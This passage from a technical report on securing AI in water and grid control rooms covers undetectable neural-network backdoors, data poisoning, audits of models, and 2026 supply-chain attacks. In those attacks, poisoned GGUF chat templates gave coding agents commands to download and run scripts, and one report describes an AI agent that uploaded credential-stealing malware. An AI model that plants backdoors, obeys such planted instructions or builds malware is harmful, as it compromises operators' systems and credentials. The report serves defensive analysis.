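No efficient program can tell the altered network from a clean one if certain problems are hard to solve. For one type of network, these problems involve finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). For the other type, the problem is finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data. Unlike with the first backdoor, anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

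Both types of network have one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. Language models have many layers and training adjusts all of them, so the theorem does not prove that anyone can hide a backdoor in them from a checker who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The theorem also doesn't make ordinary backdoors undetectable, and scanners have found some. It does mean that a customer cannot clear an untrusted trainer's model by querying it, no matter how many times.

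An outsider who can only poison data has less power than the contractor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered backdoors whose triggering rule reaches the model only through the answers attached to poisoned examples. Because training can learn the rule from such examples, a checker with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with Kaneko's proof. The checker still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be possible only after an incident.

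### Whether people inspect open models

One argument for open models is that many people can look for faults in them, and the usual reply is that few do. Public training data provides evidence for both points. Casper and colleagues cite outside researchers who found hateful material and child-abuse content in widely used datasets. The researchers could do this because the data were public, but developers had been using the datasets for some time before anyone noticed the material.

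Scanner research provides only a limited check on models in use. Microsoft's researchers had themselves poisoned 45 of the 47 poisoned models in their scanner test. Outsiders have examined some popular models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models, and Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But outsiders may never examine a little-known company's version of one of these models, fine-tuned for substations and downloaded a few dozen times.

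Open weights let an operator inspect a model or hire someone to do it, which is valuable even if nobody has done so yet. An operator that relies on other people's checks should compare the cryptographic hash of its model file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) with the hash of the version they examined.

### Deep access under contract

A supplier that keeps its model private can still allow a thorough inspection. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard, which a supplier could combine. The supplier could run an auditor's programs on the model through an interface that prevents the auditor from copying the weights. It could invite auditors to work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Or it could rely on confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, as financial auditors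 do. The interface is the least proven safeguard, because an auditor may reconstruct the weights from some of the internal values the interface returns.

They argue that auditors also need the training data, documentation and internal test results, which help them choose what to examine and trace faults to particular decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on queries and treats them as the minimum for any audit. Queries carry fewer risks than deeper access and provide direct evidence of how the system behaves. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. The case for deeper access is strong where a hidden instruction could cause a control room to lose a transmission line. The auditor should still query the system as delivered, because a scan of the weights would miss a faulty filter.

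An audit covers only the version the auditor saw. The contract should therefore name the audited version and require a new check when the supplier replaces it. Few water utilities could persuade a large AI company to agree to this, so a regulator or industry association would be better placed to commission one audit for the whole sector.

### What the utility and the assistant's buyer can check

The water utility can do most of the checking itself. It has the archive, the code and the weights of its detector, and it chose the random numbers used in training, so the contractor's attack in the second theorem isn't possible here. It can retrain the model on a separate computer with the same settings and compare the results. When the detector raises an alarm, the squared errors (rᵢ − vᵢ)² show which sensors contributed most. The scanners for language models don't help here, because they search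 for memorised text. The utility can't establish from the model alone that its archive was clean, so the physical checks on the data matter.

A utility that bought its detector from a contractor would be in a weaker position. The contractor could hide a signature in the last decimal places of the readings, where staff would take it for sensor noise. Rounding the readings before they reach the detector would remove such a signature, but a contractor who expected this could make changes large enough to survive rounding. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence that averages the model's output over slightly altered inputs, which larger changes could also defeat.

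The buyer of a control-room assistant can test any version with its own grid scenarios, including planted instructions and local equipment names. If the supplier hosts the model, the buyer can do little else. It can't run Microsoft's scanner, examine the model's internal activity or confirm that the supplier is still serving the model the buyer tested. If the model is closed but installed locally, the buyer needs the supplier's permission, and perhaps its help, to scan the model's files.

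An open-weight model removes these obstacles, but the buyer still can't search the original training data. Even with a fully open model, a clean scan wouldn't rule out the kinds of backdoor that scanners miss. The buyer should therefore restrict the assistant's tools and check its proposed actions with grid software, since these precautions don't depend on finding the trigger.

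## Open and closed code: flaws, malicious components and repairs

A sound model can still run inside unsafe software. The water utility's detector needs a machine-learning framework and the smaller libraries the framework relies on. The control-room assistant needs an inference runtime and code that connects the language model to its grid tools. Most of this software is open source.

Publishing code lets both attackers and defenders search it for flaws. Users can repair their own copy without waiting for the supplier, which is useful if the supplier has closed down or has more important customers. Outsiders can propose changes, although only a project's maintainers can accept them. With closed code, customers depend on the supplier for every repair, and attackers have to work from the finished program, which takes more effort. Whether open code is safer depends on whether attackers or defenders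 search harder and how quickly users install repairs.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Too many people know a cipher's design for it to stay secret, and replacing the design takes years, whereas an army can change a key in a day. Engineers now apply the principle to security in general. A utility that wants to authenticate its sensor readings should use a published method with secret keys, not a vendor's undocumented one. Specialists have had years to look for weaknesses in the published method, and it remains secure if a contractor leaks the manual.

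The principle covers secret designs, but publishing an unrepaired flaw can still do harm. The flaw affects every copy of the program, and users can't replace it as they would a key. Researchers therefore usually report flaws privately and give the maintainers a fixed time to repair them before publishing the details. Replacing a detector's weights is also less effective than replacing a key. The utility can retrain the detector, but a new one trained on the same plant would probably make many of the same mistakes.

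### Accidental flaws and malicious components

An accidental flaw is a programming mistake that an attacker may later find a way to exploit. A malicious component is code that someone added on purpose, and it can start working as soon as the operator installs it. Operators should therefore install repairs for known flaws quickly, but wait a few days before installing other new releases in case somebody has tampered with them.

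An attacker can put malicious code into an open project by taking over a maintainer's account or by becoming a maintainer. In the best-known case of an attacker becoming a maintainer, somebody using the name Jia Tan gained maintainer rights to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, during more than two years of contributing useful work. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have opened many servers to remote access. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks later because remote logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few systems in everyday use. Part of the malicious code was only in the release package, so reading the public source code would not have revealed all of it.

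### Attacks on AI software in 2026

In *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, Tucker (2026) quoted security professionals who expected to be finding and patching holes "forever". By then, several projects and companies had published their own accounts of attacks.

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many suppliers, and a control-room assistant could easily depend on it. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main download site for Python software. These versions collected passwords and access keys from each computer they ran on and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code and that attackers had compromised earlier.

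According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them over 119,000 times. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but tells users to check anything they installed during a period of more than five hours. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the download site.

The attack was discovered because a mistake in the malware crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company. Nobody there had chosen to install the new version of LiteLLM. A code editor plug-in had brought it in as a dependency, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). LiteLLM's public source code remained clean, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that reviewers who assumed the published package matched that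 code were wrong.

On 30 April an attacker released two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, after compromising the publisher's account. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes code that stole developers' credentials and published further infected packages. A utility might use this sort of framework to train its detector.

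The next attack began in TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, and spread to AI companies. On 11 May the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attacker got the project's automatic release process to publish the malware, without stealing the project's publishing password. Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some of the project's tests.

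OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' computers and copied a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced them and Mac users had to update their apps. OpenAI found no altered software and no access to customer data.

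The attack involved one developer's computer at the French AI company Mistral and led to malicious versions of the packages customers use to access its models. According to Mistral (2026), these versions were online for roughly three hours, and some contained a mistake that stopped the malware from running. The attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring dashboards. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* quotes outside investigators who found no tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

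None of these accounts describes harm to a plant or grid. The attackers mostly wanted credentials, and a utility's developers may well have credentials that give access to its servers.

### Model files that carry code

Files in PyTorch's traditional format can contain code that runs when a program opens them, so downloading a model can be as risky as downloading a program. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of them, but it doesn't protect users who let their software run additional code from the model's repository.

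The security company JFrog found malicious repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had uploaded a fake language model containing code that stole credentials, then exposed its own keys by testing the code on itself. Hugging Face showed no warning for a second fake, even though it contained no weights. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims.

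Attackers have also spread malicious models in GGUF, a safer format for running models on local computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, all in this format. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a template that arranges the text of each conversation, and the attackers had altered the templates. The replies of two models included a command that would start a remote-control program hidden in the file. The other three gave coding agents instructions to download and run a script.

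These commands do nothing until a person or an agent runs them, and an assistant limited to grid tools cannot run them. The attackers had advertised the models as "uncensored", meaning they would not refuse requests. An operator whose usual model had refused to help with an intrusion might look for such a model.

An attacker can also reuse a trusted name. If a developer deletes an account on a model-sharing site, someone else may be able to register the name and offer a different model at the old address. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks did this on Hugging Face in 2025 and got their own code to run on Google's and Microsoft's cloud AI services.

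### The surge in discovered flaws

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

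If the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from about 700 to 1,400. But Cisco Talos found that while published flaws rose by 105% in a year, additions to CISA's list of flaws used in attacks rose by only 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). CISA's list is incomplete. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, recorded attacks on eight flaws in an open-source health-records system, none of which was on the list. Attackers began exploiting five of them within 24 hours of their entry in the public catalogue, and VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded over 1,000 attacks in 23 days.

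The surge affects closed code as well. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June, and that attackers had exploited one of them. Closed code can evidently have many flaws, but keeping it closed may still give the supplier a head start in finding them, because only Microsoft can run AI tools on its source code.

Repairs lag far behind discovery. Anthropic's partners use the Mythos model under Project Glasswing, and Anthropic also reports some findings to open-source projects itself. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts 37,966 findings with 217 repairs in Anthropic's public records of 2 November. Most of those findings were unreviewed suggestions from the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*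 (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, and that the records listed 5,087 as disclosed.

By 30 November, 629 repairs had been confirmed, about one in eight of the 5,087, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The total had not changed, so the jump from 217 may come from a different way of counting repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) judged that VulnCheck had partly misread the figures, and noted that the records leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair quietly in their own products.

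VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. The project behind curl, a data-transfer tool used in a vast number of devices, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle mentions that curl's maintainer has announced a month-long pause in reviewing reports. An operator choosing an open component should therefore find out how many people are available to repair it.

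Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will give maintainers 30 days before disclosing serious flaws and 45 days before disclosing others, instead of 90. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. That argument is sound for users who can update within days, but many isolated sites can't. Cisco Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has checked old code, though programmers and their AI tools will keep making mistakes in new code.

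### Rebuilding source code from finished programs

AI also makes closed code easier to study. Hobbyists now use it to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically compare each attempt with the original and keep making corrections.

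The same approach could work on a closed pump controller or a purchased detector if the attacker can get a copy of its software. Industrial devices often use less common processors, and some encrypt their software, so success with games is only indirect evidence. The approach doesn't work on code that runs only on a supplier's computers, because the attacker never has the program. Operators can also use it to examine closed products whose suppliers disclose little, if the licence allows it. Suppliers that rely on their code being unreadable should expect that protection to weaken over the decades that plant equipment stays in use.

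### What the defences would have stopped

The table considers an operator that would otherwise have installed the newest version of each component.

| Defence | LiteLLM | TanStack | xz | Malicious GGUF models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component list | No, but it would have shown who was affected | Same | Same | Only a list that includes models would have shown this |
| Signed release with a record of its origin | Yes, if the project had used one and users had checked it | No, the record was genuine | No, a maintainer made the release | No, the attackers were the publishers |
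| Pinned version with a hash | Yes | Yes | Until the next upgrade | Only changes made after the first download |
| Three-day wait before installing | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear, since they were still online when malspark reported them |
| Internal mirror with manual approval | Yes, if staff approved nothing new that day | Same | Only by delaying the upgrade | Only if staff inspected the template |

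A component list is mainly useful after an attack, when an operator can use it to find out in minutes whether its systems contain a compromised package, including one installed as a dependency of another program. For AI software, the list should also cover each model file, its hash, its chat template and the inference runtime. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used list formats, have fields for models and datasets.

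Pinning means specifying an exact version instead of accepting the newest. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package pinned its dependencies, and its users were unaffected. An attacker might still be able to substitute a different file under the same version number, so the operator should also store the file's hash and have the installer reject any file that doesn't match. This guarantees only that the file is the one staff chose, so it doesn't help if they chose a bad one.

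Signatures are similarly limited when an attacker controls the release process. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the TanStack attack the first documented case of malicious packages with valid proof of origin on npm, the main JavaScript download site. The proof correctly identified the project's release process, which the attacker controlled at the time. Signing would have been more useful against the LiteLLM attack, because that attacker bypassed the normal release process. LiteLLM has since begun to sign its ready-to-run packages.

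Waiting a short time before installing new releases would have prevented the LiteLLM and TanStack infections with little downside, since other people found the malware within hours. The wait works only while enough other users install new releases immediately. It can also delay urgent repairs, and the OpenEMR attacks began within a day. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scan for known flaws, and notes that two common update tools skip the wait for security updates by default.

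OpenAI had begun to introduce a waiting period when TanStack was attacked, but the two affected computers did not yet have the new settings. An internal mirror, a local store that supplies software to all of an organisation's computers, can apply the waiting period to every machine at once. It also protects operators if someone deletes a model or breaks into a download site, as happened to Hugging Face in July. But Mistral warns that mirrors may keep malicious files after the public site has removed them, so staff have to search the mirror too.

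The detector and the assistant need different update schedules. The detector takes in only 43 numbers, so an attacker has little opportunity to reach flaws in the framework. The utility can therefore keep the detector's software at the versions it tested and upgrade once or twice a year. The assistant reads text from outside the control room and uses several tools, so a serious flaw may need to be repaired within days. The operator can prepare by keeping a second copy of the assistant for testing and a set of grid questions with known answers.

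## What safety standards and law require of general-purpose tools

Software with no malicious code can still contain mistakes. If a fault in the framework gave the water utility's detector the wrong alarm threshold, a real anomaly could go unnoticed. Standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, therefore require evidence about the software and the tools that produced it. Most open-source AI tools lack this evidence because their developers did not write them for safety work.

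### Why good test results are not enough

IEC 61508 is the general standard, and standards for railways, machinery and process plants build on it. The rules described here are from its 2010 edition. It assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each safety function, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows. For functions that work continuously, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures.

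| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free running needed to demonstrate this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The last column assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, so the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, a tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05, so T must be at least about 3/λ. Testing many identical copies in parallel saves time, but only if they face the same conditions as the real system.

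*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, points out that AI developers consider 99% accuracy excellent, though it is several orders of magnitude short of what the strictest levels require. The water detector would have difficulty meeting even SIL 1. A SIL 1 function that acts only occasionally may fail in at most one of ten cases, and the detector missed four in ten readings taken during attacks. These measures are not equivalent, since a detector can miss some readings and still catch the attack, but no utility should rely on this detector alone to prevent an overflow.

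Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but a software mistake is in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Safety engineers call this a systematic fault, and a faulty tool can introduce one as easily as a programmer can. Because testing can't find all such faults, the standards also regulate how people develop software. Developers must write down requirements, review the design, trace each test to a requirement and control every change. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (The 61508 Association, 2023), the assessors' guide to the software part of IEC 61508, is 98 pages long.

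Thousands of users find and report faults in a popular framework, which gives some informal evidence in its favour. But they mostly train models for other purposes, and few record how long the software ran without failing. Its developers usually have no safety requirements to test it against, and open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty.

### Software that runs in the installed system

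The rules differ for software that runs in the plant and for tools used to produce that software. An inference runtime is part of the installed system, so it has to meet the safety integrity level (SIL) of the safety function it serves. IEC 61508 offers three compliance routes for existing software.

Route 1S is for software whose developers followed the standard from the beginning. Nearly all general-purpose AI software was developed without following it, so it cannot qualify by this route.

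Route 2S, "proven in use", relies on operating history. IEC (2016), a technical specification, explains how to claim it for functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2. By the calculation above, SIL 2 would require about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which fifty utilities could collect in seven years if they all ran the same version and recorded every failure. AI software rarely stays unchanged for that long. The detector's weights are even less suited to this route, because retraining produces new weights with no operating history. According to Omron, a maker of industrial automation equipment, a good record also can't replace the standard's requirements on random hardware failures and on how the system reacts when it detects a fault.

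That leaves Route 3S, which assesses software after it has been developed. The company building the system specifies what the software must do in its new role, then collects design documents and test records to show that it does. The company must also identify how the software could fail and show that functions the system doesn't need can't interfere with the ones it needs. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes using this kind of assessment for machine-learning components too. Route 3S is demanding for a framework with millions of lines of code, but less so for a small runtime that only multiplies and adds.

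IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, has a lighter rule for "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which is software that was not developed for medical devices or whose development records are inadequate. The device maker must record the exact version, specify what it needs the software to do, and check the published list of known faults for any that could harm a patient. The standard doesn't apply to waterworks, but a utility could sensibly keep the same records for any component whose failure would be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

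### Tools used to build the system

IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes by the harm their faults could do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the running software. A T2 tool, such as one that measures test coverage, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one (UL, 2024). A T3 tool, such as an optimising compiler, produces output that contributes to the running software. The developer must justify the choice of every tool, and for T3 must also have evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without this evidence, IEC 61508 still permits the tool if effective measures control any failures its faults could cause.

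The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, classifies each tool by whether a malfunction could introduce or miss a fault that affects safety, and by how likely the developer is to detect the malfunction. If the tool can't affect safety, or the developer would very probably notice the error, the tool gets confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. Otherwise, a medium chance of detection leads to TCL2 and a low chance to TCL3. The developer can qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool by testing it, assessing how its makers developed it, or in some cases citing experience with it.

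In aviation, DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A tool that could introduce an error into flight software gets TQL-1 to TQL-4, depending on how critical that software is, while one that could only fail to detect an error gets TQL-4 or TQL-5. A tool needs no qualification if engineers fully verify its output by other means.

*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that under both ISO 26262 and DO-330, a tool's user is fully responsible for qualifying it, and the qualification holds for only one application. A utility therefore can't simply reuse a carmaker's qualification of the same tool. The supplier can help by providing a kit with test reports, requirements and a list of error messages.

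### Where the parts of a machine-learning system belong

IEC 61508 does not mention machine-learning frameworks, so the table applies its definitions to parts that its drafters did not have in mind.

| Part | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, alarm threshold, inference runtime, operating system | Installed software | They determine the output during operation |
| Code that rescales sensor readings | Installed software, and T3 during training | It prepares the data in both |
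| Training framework | T3, though some dispute this | It calculates the weights |
| Converter that prepares the model for the runtime | T3 | It could change the weights |
| Scripts that clean or label training data | T3 | Their mistakes reach the weights through training |
| Script that measures recall | T2 | It could hide a fault but not cause one |
| Editor for project notes | T1 | Nothing it produces reaches the plant |

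*Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* (2022) found gaps at several of these points. TensorFlow Lite, which converts models for small devices, was not qualified, and Keras, which the water detector ran on, would also have needed qualification. Someone might be able to qualify the runtime, but it needed Linux, which was not qualified either. Suppliers may have filled some of these gaps since then, so an operator should ask for current certificates.

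A language model that writes program code for a safety system is also a T3 tool. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, predicts that off-the-shelf products will contain more and more of this code. Engineers can at least review it line by line, which they can't do with a model's weights.

### The dispute over the training framework

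The framework is arguably a T3 tool because, like a compiler, it can pass its own errors directly into its output, in this case the model's weights. It may deserve even more suspicion than a compiler, because an engineer can compare a compiled program with its source code, but a model has no source code that spells out what it should do. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that certification depends on tracing code to requirements, which is not straightforward for learned models.

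The opposing argument is that a flawless framework can still produce a dangerous model, for instance from poor data, so the developer has to establish safety by testing the finished model. Those tests will also catch harmful framework faults. ISO 26262 and DO-330 partly support this argument, since they waive tool qualification if other checks would reveal the tool's errors.

The two sides differ mainly over how much such tests would find. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that data serve as a learned component's specification, and that this specification is always incomplete. A framework fault that affects only unusual readings could therefore escape the tests. Tests are also weaker if they run on the same framework. If the framework miscalculated the detector's error ε during both training and testing, the results could look consistent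 and still be wrong. Running the tests on independently written software removes this weakness.

For small networks there is a stronger check that doesn't depend on the framework at all. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, review tools that try to prove statements of the form

x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∈ Y

meaning that for every input x in a chosen set X, the network's output f(x) lies in an acceptable set Y. For the detector, X could contain all combinations of readings in which one tank is above its overflow mark and the other 42 signals are in their normal ranges, and Y could contain the errors large enough to raise an alarm. The tool then either proves the statement, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, researchers have checked properties of a neural network for regulating a cooling tower in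 this way.

The best tools have verified networks with tens of thousands of simple units, so they can probably verify the detector, but they cannot verify the language model behind the assistant. A proof also covers only the property that someone specified, and it usually treats the network as mathematics, so it doesn't show that the runtime computes the network correctly.

The training framework clearly meets IEC 61508's definition of a T3 tool, but qualifying it would be a poor use of a small utility's money. The provision for controlling a tool's failures fits the detector better. The utility can test the trained model on separate software and fit a float switch that stops the pumps regardless of the model's output. This reasoning is less convincing if the model itself has to carry out a safety function, because the utility then has to rely on the tests alone.

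### Standards written for AI, and where they stop

| Document | Field | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | All industries | In draft; comments on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | In development in September 2025 |
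| IEC 61511 | Process plants | In force, without rules for neural networks |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified an adequate set of methods for Class III.

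The successor is meant to turn this into requirements that developers apply alongside the ordinary safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The British standards body, BSI, adds that the new document covers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives AI development frameworks more attention than the general standards do. Its clause on confidence in tools has one part for these frameworks and another for all other tools. In *ISO/PAS 8800*, Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, interprets this as a direct application of the ISO 26262 rules. The ISO document also states that detailed requirements for AI are not yet possible because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project has to build its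 own argument that its system is safe.

The aviation draft comes from a joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the draft's W-shaped process, in which engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will run it. Aviation regulators are likely to accept the finished standard as a way to comply with their rules. Separating these two stages would also help a utility, because a detector that passed its tests on a laptop may behave differently on a pump station's small computer.

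Process plants have the least guidance. IEC 61511 governs their safety instrumented systems, the separate sensors and controllers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. Fink and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the standard did not consider neural networks for these systems. An engineer who used one would therefore have no rules in the standard to demonstrate compliance with, although the omission isn't a ban. IEC 61508 lists AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above.

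In the nuclear sector, Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, so that other equipment or staff can handle the model's failures. It considers models that keep learning during operation usually impossible to justify, because someone would have to show in advance that every possible change was safe. For all these plants, the practical approach today is to use AI to advise or optimise and conventional equipment to carry out the shutdown.

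### Who must do the checking under EU law

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider. This is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A utility that trains a detector for its own use is therefore a provider. If the utility buys a detector instead, the supplier is the provider and the utility is a "deployer", with lighter duties such as following the instructions and assigning people to oversee the system.

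The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, document the system and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. For these infrastructure systems, the provider assesses compliance itself. The Act doesn't require anyone to qualify a framework, but a provider who can't explain why its tools are trustworthy will find the risk assessment hard to write. Railway equipment mostly falls under separate EU legislation.

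The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed the definition of a safety component.

| Situation | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components of infrastructure listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Infrastructure system already in use before December 2027 | Only after a significant change to its design |
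| Existing system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance unrelated to safety do not count, unless their failure would be dangerous.

Both running examples are therefore near the boundary. The Act's introductory text gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example of a safety component, but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A detector used only to detect intruders may fall outside the high-risk rules, but using the same model to warn of burst pipes may bring it within them. The control-room assistant looks like user assistance unless staff rely on its figures for a line's spare capacity, because a wrong answer could then overload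 the line. The utility should write down the intended purpose early and keep to it.

An operator that uses a general-purpose assistant as a safety component also becomes a provider and assumes a provider's duties, even if it did not intend to. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The operator should check for such a clause before it buys.

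### Open-source components under EU law

Anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking this rule. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The maintainers of PyTorch therefore don't have to give the utility any documents or help, so the utility must gather the evidence itself or pay someone to do it.

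The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so the developer of an open-weight language model can't rely on it. But a utility that downloads the weights from a foreign developer may find nobody willing to sign an agreement.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital parts, requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in other people's components, including open-source ones that nobody sells, so that these don't compromise the product's security. A company that sells a pump monitor can check, for example, whether a component receives regular security updates and whether public databases list known flaws in it. If the manufacturer finds a flaw, it must report it to the component's maintainers and deal with it in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code with the maintainers.

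Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A detector that a utility builds for itself is not on the market, so the manufacturer's duties don't apply to it. Due diligence about security doesn't establish that a component calculates correctly, so a pump monitor can satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act and still lack the evidence that IEC 61508 requires.

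## Verifying open-source machine-learning software: the work and how to reduce it

The water utility's detector needs only a little arithmetic to judge a set of readings, but producing and running it requires a lot of other people's code. Because this code lacks safety evidence, the utility has to either check each step between training and operation or arrange the system so that less evidence is necessary.

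### The detector's tool chain

Suppose the utility trains the detector in Keras and TensorFlow. An exporter writes the model to a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for moving models between tools. An optimiser may then simplify the model, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the processor. At the pump station, an inference runtime such as ONNX Runtime runs the model on a small computer with ordinary Linux.

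| Link | What could go wrong unnoticed | Missing evidence | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | It miscalculates the errors on the training data, and the alarm threshold ends up too high | Requirements for each calculation, with tests traced to them | Recalculating the errors and threshold from the finished weights in separate software |
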